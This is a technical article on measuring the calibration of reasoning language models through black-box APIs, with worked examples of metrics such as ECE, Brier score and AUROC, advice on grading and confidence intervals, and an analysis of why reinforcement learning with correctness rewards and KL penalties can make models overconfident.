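# Measuring the confidence of reasoning models without access to their internals, and why reinforcement learning can make them overconfident

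## Reasoning models, confidence and black-box access

Confidence estimation means assigning each of a language model's answers a probability of being correct. This is awkward with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before their final answer. Most people use the strongest of these models through an API (application programming interface), a service that accepts a prompt and returns text, usually without the probabilities the model used to generate it. Users can still ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Both methods can give estimates that are too high, and one suspected cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training that gives reasoning models much of their ability.

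### How a language model assigns probabilities to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the response ends. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then a product with one factor per token:

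P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In this way the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and each reply a user sees is one draw from it. A setting called temperature, T, controls how varied the draws are. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and higher values spread it more evenly.

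A reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, Claude models use this reasoning to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop the paths that fail, which improves their performance on mathematics, coding and other complex tasks. OpenAI says the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

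The chain of reasoning also changes what a token probability means. Many different chains can end in the same answer, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

P(answer) = Σ P(chain) × P(answer | chain)

Once a model has written "12 times 12, which makes", the token "144" is nearly certain to follow, even if the model should have multiplied two other numbers. The token's high probability shows only that the answer fits what the model has just written. A single response gives little information about whether a second run would have reasoned differently and reached another answer.

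### Reinforcement learning in outline

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and usually then to imitate good replies. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model generates responses, each response receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The reference policy is the model as it was before this stage, treated as a probability distribution over responses. Many developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the reference policy. A coefficient, written beta, sets the strength of the penalty.

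The reward can come from people or from an automatic check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. People tend to prefer correct responses, but they also care about tone, length and much else, and the reward reflects all of these preferences.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses questions whose final answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or coding tasks with tests. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) credit reinforcement learning with the multi-step reasoning of early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. In a common version of RLVR, the model generates a group of responses to one problem, say sixteen. If four are correct, those four get a reward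 of 1 and the other twelve get 0. The procedure then compares each reward with the group's average of 0.25, making the correct responses more probable and the others less probable. If all sixteen are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. In the basic version, the program checks only the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model wrote it with hesitation or with complete confidence.

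### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecasts are calibrated at that level. If it rains on only fifty, they are overconfident, meaning that the confidence is higher than the success rate. The same definition applies to language models, with "the answer is right" in place of "it rains". Mei and colleagues define perfect calibration as the condition that, for every value of p, a proportion p of the answers with confidence p are correct.

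Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. One wrong answer given with 70% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, just as one dry day after a 70% forecast of rain doesn't show that the forecaster is. A model can also be calibrated on trivia but overconfident on graduate physics, so a claim that a model is calibrated needs to specify the set of questions.

A confidence score can be calibrated and still be of little use. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster who announces 100% before every wet day and 60% before every dry one is grossly overconfident on the dry days, but anyone who keeps a record will learn that 60% means no rain. The second forecaster has perfect discrimination, because the forecasts rank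 every wet day above every dry one. For a language model, discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Adjusting scores using past results can often correct poor calibration, but it can't produce a ranking from a score that is the same for every question.

### An early repair with token probabilities

Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities found in 2022 that reinforcement learning could damage calibration, and that in one case the damage was easy to undo. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested the company's own models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with lettered options and took the probability that a model gave to each letter as its confidence in that option. Before any reinforcement learning, the largest models were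 well calibrated on a wide range of such tests. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues then ran a quick experiment on a version of the models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor. This did not surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward. But when they recomputed the probabilities at a single temperature of 2.5 for three different evaluations, most of the miscalibration disappeared.

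Suppose the model gives 97% to one of two options and 3% to the other. Raising both numbers to the power 1/2.5 and rescaling them turns 97% into about 80% and 3% into about 20%. The model's preferred option stays the same. On two-option questions, so does the order of the answers from most to least certain, so the adjustment improves calibration without changing discrimination. The same setting worked for three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had sharpened the probabilities by roughly the same factor everywhere, without erasing the difference between answers the model had good grounds for and those it did not.

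It is doubtful how far this finding generalizes. Kadavath and colleagues tested only one training recipe, and they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. They also measured confidence as the probability of an answer letter immediately after the question, with no chain of reasoning in between. Their experiment predates today's reasoning models and does not show how RLVR affects calibration.

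### What providers expose in 2026

Mei and colleagues divide methods for estimating confidence into white-box methods, which use a model's token probabilities or internal activations, and black-box methods, which do not. A user with black-box access can send prompts and read the answers, but cannot see token probabilities, internal states or, often, the reasoning text. Mei and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading closed reasoning models generally allowed only black-box access. The providers' documentation in late 2026 describes much the same access.

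OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for token log probabilities ("logprobs") and temperature from any request that does not set the reasoning effort to "none". Some of the smaller models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol also reject it, so if the same rule applies to them, developers cannot get token probabilities from them. Where token probabilities are available, they are a poor guide to confidence in a reasoned answer, because they describe the model answering without reasoning. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning, though developers can see how many reasoning tokens the model used and can request a summary on models that support it.

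Anthropic imposes similar limits. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API call Claude. The layer ignores requests for token probabilities, always returns that field empty, and gives one answer per request. For Claude 4.7 and later models, it rejects any temperature below 1 and treats any higher value as 1, so users cannot vary the temperature. Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought. It offers a summary written by a different model, but Claude 5 and later models leave the summary out unless the developer asks for it. Counting expressions of doubt in the summary to gauge Claude's confidence would partly measure the summariser's writing style. Asking Claude to reproduce its reasoning in the reply is not a reliable alternative, because several recent models may refuse.

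Access to token probabilities appears to vary across Google's Gemini models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them in July 2025 as a new feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a later thread on Google's developer forum, a developer reported that requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to fail with an error message that the model did not support the feature. Another developer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither model named in the title returned token probabilities, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. These user reports are weaker evidence than a documented policy. Google also offers developers summaries of the model's raw thoughts.

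Models with published weights are the exception, because anyone who runs one on their own hardware can read every token probability and the reasoning. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, write their raw chain of thought to a separate channel of the output, as the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

The 2022 correction cannot be used on a closed model, because it needs the probability of each option and the API does not return it. Raising the sampling temperature would be no substitute, even where a provider allowed it. The setting acts on every token, so a temperature of 2.5 would probably garble the chain of reasoning before it usefully changed the spread of final answers. A user could estimate the missing probabilities by sampling the model many times and apply the formula to the estimates. But if all ten samples give the same answer, the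 estimate is 100%, and the formula leaves 100% unchanged at any temperature. Corrections that work for a black-box user have to start from questions whose answers the user already knows.

### Asking and sampling

A black-box user can only read the model's answers and send more prompts. Two families of methods work within these limits. The first is to ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, for example as a number between 0 and 100. This is called verbalised confidence. It takes only a few extra tokens, but the number is generated text like any other, so any connection to the model's internal probabilities depends on training.

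The second family of methods uses repeated sampling. The user sends the same question in several separate requests and counts how often each final answer appears. If seven of ten responses give the same answer, that answer has a self-consistency of 0.7. This fraction is a rough estimate of P(answer), the total probability of the answer across all chains of reasoning, which no API reports. The method requires nothing from the model except answers. Sampling multiplies the cost, however, because each sample has its own chain of reasoning and providers charge for reasoning tokens they do not show. Self-consistency also measures only how reliably the model arrives at an answer, so a wrong answer can score highly if the model repeats the same mistake. A hybrid score takes a weighted average of verbalised confidence and self-consistency.

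Users of a confidence score usually act on it by accepting the answer, sending it to a person for review or refusing to give one. For example, an insurer might use a model to read claims and propose payments, where a clerk's review costs $10 and a wrong payment costs $200. At 97% confidence, the expected loss from accepting a proposal is $6, so a review isn't worth its cost. If answers with that score are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss is $40, and the insurer loses money on average by skipping the review. The safety of a fixed cut-off for accepting answers therefore depends on calibration. An insurer with enough clerks to check the most doubtful fifth of its claims can use a badly calibrated score, provided that wrong proposals tend to get the lowest scores.

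## Building a test and scoring the confidence

The insurer can't look up how well calibrated its model is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. Even if figures were published, they would describe other people's questions, so the insurer has to run its own test. It gives the model questions with known answers, records a confidence and a grade for each answer, and compares the two. The comparison takes a few lines of code, and most mistakes happen earlier, during data collection.

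### Choosing the questions

The test questions should resemble the questions the model will be asked in practice, because calibration depends on the set of questions, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues stress in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). The insurer should therefore draw a random sample of past claims for which it knows the correct payment.

The sample also needs enough wrong answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many models have largely saturated big, well-known benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, meaning they get nearly everything right. Suppose a model answers 196 of 200 questions correctly and states 100% confidence every time. Its calibration looks excellent because its confidence is only two points too high, but any estimate of its discrimination depends on four wrong answers.

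These two requirements conflict. Questions chosen because the model fails on them produce plenty of errors, but they make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. It is safer to keep the random sample and make it larger. At an error rate of 5%, a thousand claims yield about fifty wrong answers. If grading that many costs too much, the insurer can oversample difficult kinds of claim, as long as it picks them by features it can see beforehand, such as several injured parties, and weights the results to match each kind's usual share of claims.

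### Fixing the prompt and the settings

Before the first run, the tester should record the model version, the prompt, the reasoning effort, the output limit, the number of samples per question and how the model is asked for its confidence. Changing any of these can change the accuracy, the confidence or both. The output limit matters especially for reasoning models, because a chain of thought that reaches the limit ends without an answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per response, and *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) allowed 32,000.

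Even where a provider lets users set the temperature, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it to make results repeatable, unless the lower temperature is itself being studied. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the run-to-run noise but triples the variance between questions, so the result depends more on which questions are in the test.

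Asking a model for its confidence might also change its answers. Zeng and colleagues checked for this by comparing their models' accuracy with published figures, and found close agreement. A user without published figures can check by asking the model some of the questions again without requesting its confidence.

### Grading the answers

Grading turns each answer into a 1 (right) or a 0 (wrong). For mathematics and other short answers, a program usually extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. Such programs seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one because of its format. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the checker marked 0.028672 wrong because the reference answer was written as 448/15625, which is the same number. Over 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, this checker rejected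 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports the same pattern for other rule-based checkers, which rejected between 5% and 22% of right answers, depending on the checker and the dataset.

The problem can be much worse outside mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that rule-based checkers accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general-science questions. It also reports that the method of extracting the final answer can by itself change a model's MATH score by up to 10 points, and that some reference answers are wrong.

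A grader that rejects some correct answers makes a model look more overconfident than it is. A model that is right 90% of the time but always states 100% confidence is overconfident by 10 points. If the grader rejects one in ten of its correct answers, its measured accuracy drops to 81% and its apparent overconfidence rises to 19 points.

Language models can grade free-form answers that a program can't compare, but they err in both directions. On the same 500 MATH problems, a language-model judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, enough to hide a lot of overconfidence. Other judges do far better. Ilia and Aziz (*A Tale of Two Error Categories*, 2026) collected human grades for answers to trivia questions and found that GPT-5.4-mini and even the small Llama 8B were among the graders that agreed best with people. They also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation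 and found that 91% used an automatic grader, but only 23% of those compared it with human judgement.

Testing the grader takes little effort. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a trial on constructed cases: exact answers, right answers in other notation, wrong answers, integers off by one and empty answers. The grader made three mistakes, all on empty answers. Constructed cases don't cover everything a model might write, so the tester should also read a sample of real outputs. Confident answers that the grader rejected need the closest check because they add most to the apparent overconfidence, but checking only those would correct only the errors that make the model look overconfident. The tester should choose a grader before looking at any confidence results. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that choosing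 it afterwards can raise a favoured method's ranking.

### Malformed replies and refusals

Some replies have no usable answer or confidence. The model may run out of tokens, leave out the confidence or write it in a form that the scoring program can't read. Researchers commonly drop these replies. Zeng and colleagues excluded fewer than 1.5% of cases, and Del and colleagues lost fewer than 1% of their questions. Losses this small probably do little harm, but larger ones can distort the results. Hard questions tend to need the longest chains of thought, so they are the most likely to hit the output limit and be dropped.

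*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports accuracy for all responses, but confidence metrics only for those with a valid score. This difference can mislead readers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and runs out of tokens on the other ten. It states 100% confidence in every answer it completes. Its overall accuracy is 60%, but its accuracy on the 90 completed answers is 67%, so its measured overconfidence is 33 points. A reader who saw only the 60% and the 33 points would wrongly infer that the model's average confidence was 93%, and so that it had sometimes expressed doubt. To prevent this, the tester can report the number of replies without a valid score and give accuracy both with those replies counted as wrong and with them excluded.

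Refusals can distort a comparison even more. On two tests of factual knowledge, Zeng and colleagues computed calibration only over the questions each model attempted. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, did not attempt 2,492 questions. Skywork-32B, a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, did not attempt 63. The two calibration figures therefore cover very different sets of questions, and the ordinary model's set probably excludes many of the questions on which its confidence was lowest. A fairer comparison reports the share of questions each model attempted and scores both models on the questions that both answered.

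### Four ways to score the confidence

The tester now has a list of n answers, each with a confidence c between 0 and 1 and a grade y of 0 or 1. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, usually ten bands of equal width. It then averages the gap between each group's accuracy and its mean confidence, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

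Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 95% confidence in eight answers, of which six are right, and 60% in the other two, of which one is right. The first group's accuracy is 75%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. The second group's accuracy is 50%, so its gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18.

ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also reports positive calibration error, which uses the same formula but counts only groups whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. Both groups in the example are overconfident, so the positive calibration error is also 0.18. If both answers given with 60% confidence had been right, that group would have been underconfident by 0.40, raising the ECE to 0.24 and lowering the positive calibration error to 0.16.

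The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and grade, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (c − y)²

In the example, each right answer at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum and each wrong one adds 0.9025. The right answer at 60% adds 0.16 and the wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.34, and dividing it by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.234.

A model can't improve its expected Brier score by misstating its chance of being right. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which simplifies to (c − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero only when c equals p. Measures with this property are called proper scoring rules.

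Negative log-likelihood (NLL), or log loss, is another proper scoring rule:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ [y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]

Log loss penalizes confident errors much more severely than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong answer is 3.0 at 95% confidence, 6.9 at 99.9%, and infinite at 100%, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Models often state 100%, so a tester who uses log loss has to cap the confidence below that, and the choice of cap can largely determine the result.

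AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means no ability to rank. The example has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in six pairs, the two tie in 13, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in two. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (6 + 6.5) / 21, or about 0.60.

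The table compares the model's stated confidence with three other ways of scoring the same ten answers.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for eight answers, 60% for two (as stated) | 0.18 | 0.234 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 100% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.50 |
| 75% for the eight, 50% for the two | 0 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

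A constant 70% has a perfect ECE because seven of the ten answers are right. It also beats the stated confidence on the Brier score and log loss, but it can't rank the answers. The stated confidence is badly scaled but contains a little information about which answers are right. Replacing each stated value with its group's actual accuracy, as in the last row, keeps that information and gives the best Brier score of the four. With only ten answers, the group accuracies are far too uncertain to use in practice.

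The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how to split it into three parts. The first, miscalibration, is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, here 0.034. The second, discrimination, is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, here 0.010. It is subtracted because it reflects useful differences between the groups. The third is the overall accuracy times the error rate, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which doesn't depend on the confidence scores. The Brier score is therefore 0.034 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.234.

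Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. Del and colleagues chose it for that reason, since stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and self-consistency can take only a few values. Which matters more to the insurer depends on whether it applies a fixed cut-off or reviews the most doubtful fifth of its claims.

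AUROC also depends on the grader. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that grading errors unrelated to the confidence score only add noise to a comparison of scores, while errors that correlate with it skew the ranking. Even unrelated errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5, and the better the score, the more its AUROC falls. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and the grader marks a random tenth of those wrong. A score with a true AUROC of 0.80 will come out at about 0.74, and one with 0.60 at about 0.58. The order stays the same in this example, but real graders often change it. When Ilia and Aziz ranked seven confidence scores using their worst graders, the score that was best by human grades often came fourth to sixth.

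### When a model always claims certainty

If a model states 100% for every answer, all the answers fall into one group with a confidence of 1. With accuracy a, the formula gives

ECE = |a − 1| = 1 − a

so the ECE equals the error rate. If further training raises the accuracy of such a model from 60% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.20. That looks like a large improvement in calibration, but the model still claims certainty every time and gives no more warning of its errors than before. As long as the model claims certainty throughout, its ECE can fall only because its accuracy has risen.

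Ma and colleagues note that ECE can fall during reinforcement learning simply because accuracy improves, and they report positive calibration error to characterise overconfidence better. But this measure has the same problem. If a model always reports 100% confidence, all its answers fall into one overconfident group, so positive calibration error, like ECE, equals the error rate and falls with it. The Brier score does too, because each wrong answer adds 1 and each right answer adds 0.

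If a model is overconfident in every group, the absolute-value signs make no difference, and the ECE equals the mean confidence minus the accuracy. A lower ECE may then mean that the model has become less confident, more accurate or both, and comparing the mean confidence before and after shows which.

If a model claims certainty on every question, its ECE equals 1 minus its accuracy, so readers can check published results for this pattern. For example, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) lists a model trained with RLVR that has an accuracy of 63.0%, an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. We would expect these figures from a model that claims certainty on practically every question.

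### How the grouping affects ECE

ECE depends on how the tester groups the answers, and small groups inflate it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives six answers, each with a 70% chance of being right. The share that turns out right will miss 70% by 15 points on average. Sixty such answers in ten groups of six would produce an ECE of about 0.15 from chance alone. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with 200 predictions in 15 bands of equal width, and the measured error was consistently well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so a small test is especially unreliable for confirming that a model is well calibrated.

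Roelofs and colleagues found less bias when every group contained the same number of answers. Zeng and colleagues report this variant as adaptive calibration error, and in their main results it was always within about 0.02 of ordinary ECE. But equal-size groups are awkward for verbalised confidence because models favour round numbers. If 80 of 100 answers have a stated confidence of 95%, the program has to split identical scores arbitrarily between several groups. When a model uses only a few values, making each value its own group is simpler.

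Fixed boundaries can also make ECE jump after a small change in confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 50% confidence, and five are right. The ECE is 0. If the confidence of the right answers falls to 49.9% and that of the wrong ones rises to 50.1%, a group boundary at 50% separates them, and the ECE rises to about 0.50. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) replaces the groups with a moving average. At each level of confidence, the method averages the differences between grade and confidence, giving more weight to answers with similar confidence. It chooses the width of the smoothing automatically, and free software is available for it. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports results with equal-width groups, equal-size groups and smoothing, so readers can check whether a conclusion depends on the grouping.

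### Intervals, and what 60 problems can show

Any of these figures would change with other questions, or with new responses to the same ones, so each needs a confidence interval. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing such tests, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

Many studies test reasoning models on the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Suppose a model solves 42 of them, an accuracy of 70%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests, runs from 57% to 80%. If the model always reports 100% confidence, its ECE is 0.30, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.43. Discrimination is just as uncertain, because only 18 answers are wrong. By a standard approximation, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has an interval from about 0.62 to 0.88,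 so the model's ranking could be anywhere from weak to very good.

The bootstrap is the usual tool for metrics that have no simple formula for a confidence interval. The program draws 60 problems at random from the test's 60, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the metric on this set and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the model answered each problem several times, each draw of a problem should include all of its responses. The interval then reflects both the choice of problems and the randomness of the responses.

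A bootstrap that redraws the responses but keeps the same questions measures only how much the result would change if the model took the same test again. Del and colleagues did this by generating ten responses per question, repeatedly drawing some of them and recalculating the AUROC. For a single stated confidence on the 60 AIME problems, the AUROC was 66.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points even after averaging over three models. The choice of problems would add further uncertainty. Their method also understates the noise when each draw includes most of the ten responses, since any two draws of eight share at least six.

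Repeated responses help, but only up to a point. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part from differences between questions and a part from randomness within each question. With K responses per question,

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within questions / K) / n

In Miller's illustration, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between responses to the same question is 1/6. For 60 problems with one response each, the 95% margin on accuracy is then about 12.7 percentage points. Eight responses per problem reduce it to 8.2, but adding more responses can't reduce it below 7.3. A tester who treated the 480 responses as independent would report a margin of 4.5 points, which is much too narrow.

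The same error arises when questions come in related groups. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. A bootstrap can avoid this error by drawing whole groups. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) redraws students and keeps each student's responses together. The insurer would likewise keep claims from a single accident together.

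Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues found this when they simulated accuracy on tests of up to 100 questions. The common normal approximation had the same problem, and at 100 questions its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, both methods give an interval of zero width. With 60 problems, a bootstrap interval is best treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

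Testing two models on the same questions and analysing the difference question by question, as Miller recommends, recovers some precision because the models tend to get the same questions wrong. If both score near 70% on the 60 problems, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 points when the tester ignores the pairing, and about 12 with pairing if the correlation between the models' results is 0.5. A margin of three points on one model's accuracy would take about 900 questions.

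## Why reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident

A test can show that a model is overconfident, but not why. Researchers have proposed several causes. Some affect the agreement between repeated samples, some affect the wording of an answer, and some affect token probabilities that a black-box user never sees. Evidence for a cause may therefore not apply to the confidence score that a particular user relies on.

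### Pretraining penalises miscalibration

During pretraining, a model's loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. This cross-entropy loss is the log loss from the previous section. It is a proper scoring rule, so wrong probabilities always give a higher loss on average than the true ones.

If a model assigns 70% probability to its favourite answer on a set of two-option questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Assigning 60% instead would lower the loss to 0.673. Correcting miscalibration is an easy way to lower the loss, and training tends to make such improvements.

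Nakkiran and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. They treat responses with the same meaning as one answer, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together, and define the model's confidence as the total probability of its most likely answer. They estimate it by sampling, which makes it the same quantity as self-consistency. They then consider a family of rules for adjusting the model's probabilities, such as "whenever confidence is 70%, scale down every wording of the most likely answer". They call a model locally loss-optimal if no rule in the family can lower its loss, and prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal.

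To show that a real model meets the theorem's condition, Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps, and they could prove only weaker versions of them. The first is that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy for the network to learn, and the second is that these adjustments are easy to learn. The adjustments may be hard to learn because a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely by the right amount, it has to change the probability of the first token, and the size of the change depends on how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". So the network has to be able to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, but it doesn't have to predict which answer is right.

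A model can plausibly do this for a question about a capital city. For a competition problem it usually can't, because it reaches the answer only by working through the solution. The argument for calibration therefore no longer applies to problems where reasoning is useful, because the model couldn't have answered them at once.

The resulting error can be overconfidence or underconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the most frequent of 50 sampled answers was almost always right but made up only a small plurality of the samples. Pretrained models that answered the same kinds of problem immediately were well calibrated. The researchers also tested the condition itself by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 models to predict the model's own answers from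 the question. Models whose answers the add-on predicted well also tended to be well calibrated.

### A correctness reward does not

Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward, so the theorem linking training to calibration doesn't apply. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude only that there is no longer a reason to expect calibration. Their theory neither rules out calibration nor predicts overconfidence in particular.

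A short calculation supplies the direction. Return to the two-option questions where the favourite is right 60% of the time, and let the model give its favourite with probability q. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

A calibrated model with q = 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.52, while a model that always gives its favourite answer gets 0.60. The reward therefore keeps rising until all samples agree. At that point, the model has a self-consistency of 100% but is wrong on 40% of the questions. This calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish the questions where its favourite answer is right from those where it is wrong. If it could, it would get a higher reward by switching answers on the latter.

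*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in general terms, arguing that a reward of 1 or 0 makes accuracy the objective and that, because accuracy isn't a proper scoring rule, the trained model should be overconfident. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) are among the papers that describe the effect as an incentive to guess. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess with a 5% chance of success is worth making.

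### Sharpening under a KL penalty

A KL penalty limits how far this process can go. Training then maximises

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model's distribution over responses, R(y) is the reward for response y and π_ref is the reference policy. The KL term is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses that the model generates. The best possible distribution under this objective is

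π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective and rearrange, which gives J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so J is highest when π = π*. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A smaller beta makes the factor steeper.

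Suppose a reference policy gives its top answer a probability of 60% and that answer is right 60% of the time, so the policy is calibrated. Suppose also that the learned reward is higher by 1 for the top answer than for any other. At beta = 1, the top answer has a weight of 0.6 × e = 1.63 against 0.4 for all the others, so its probability rises to 80%. At beta = 0.5, the factor is e² = 7.39 and the probability rises to 92%. The top answer is still the same and still right 60% of the time, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from zero to 20 points at beta = 1 and 32 points at beta = 0.5.

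The example needs a reward that favours an answer whether or not it is right. A reward model can do this if it makes the same mistakes as the model it scores. Some researchers also train without an answer key and reward the most common answer in a group of responses, which reproduces the example exactly. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses this majority-vote reward. It identifies directly reinforcing the answer as an easy shortcut to collapse, and proposes leaving the answer tokens out of the update.

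With a correct answer key, the formula gives a very different result on the training questions, because the reward goes to the right answer even where the favourite is wrong. At beta = 1, a right answer with a reference probability of 40% rises to 64% and becomes the new favourite, and one that starts at 60% rises to 80%. A model that reached this optimum on every two-option question would be underconfident, because its majority answer would be right every time with an agreement of only 64% or 80%.

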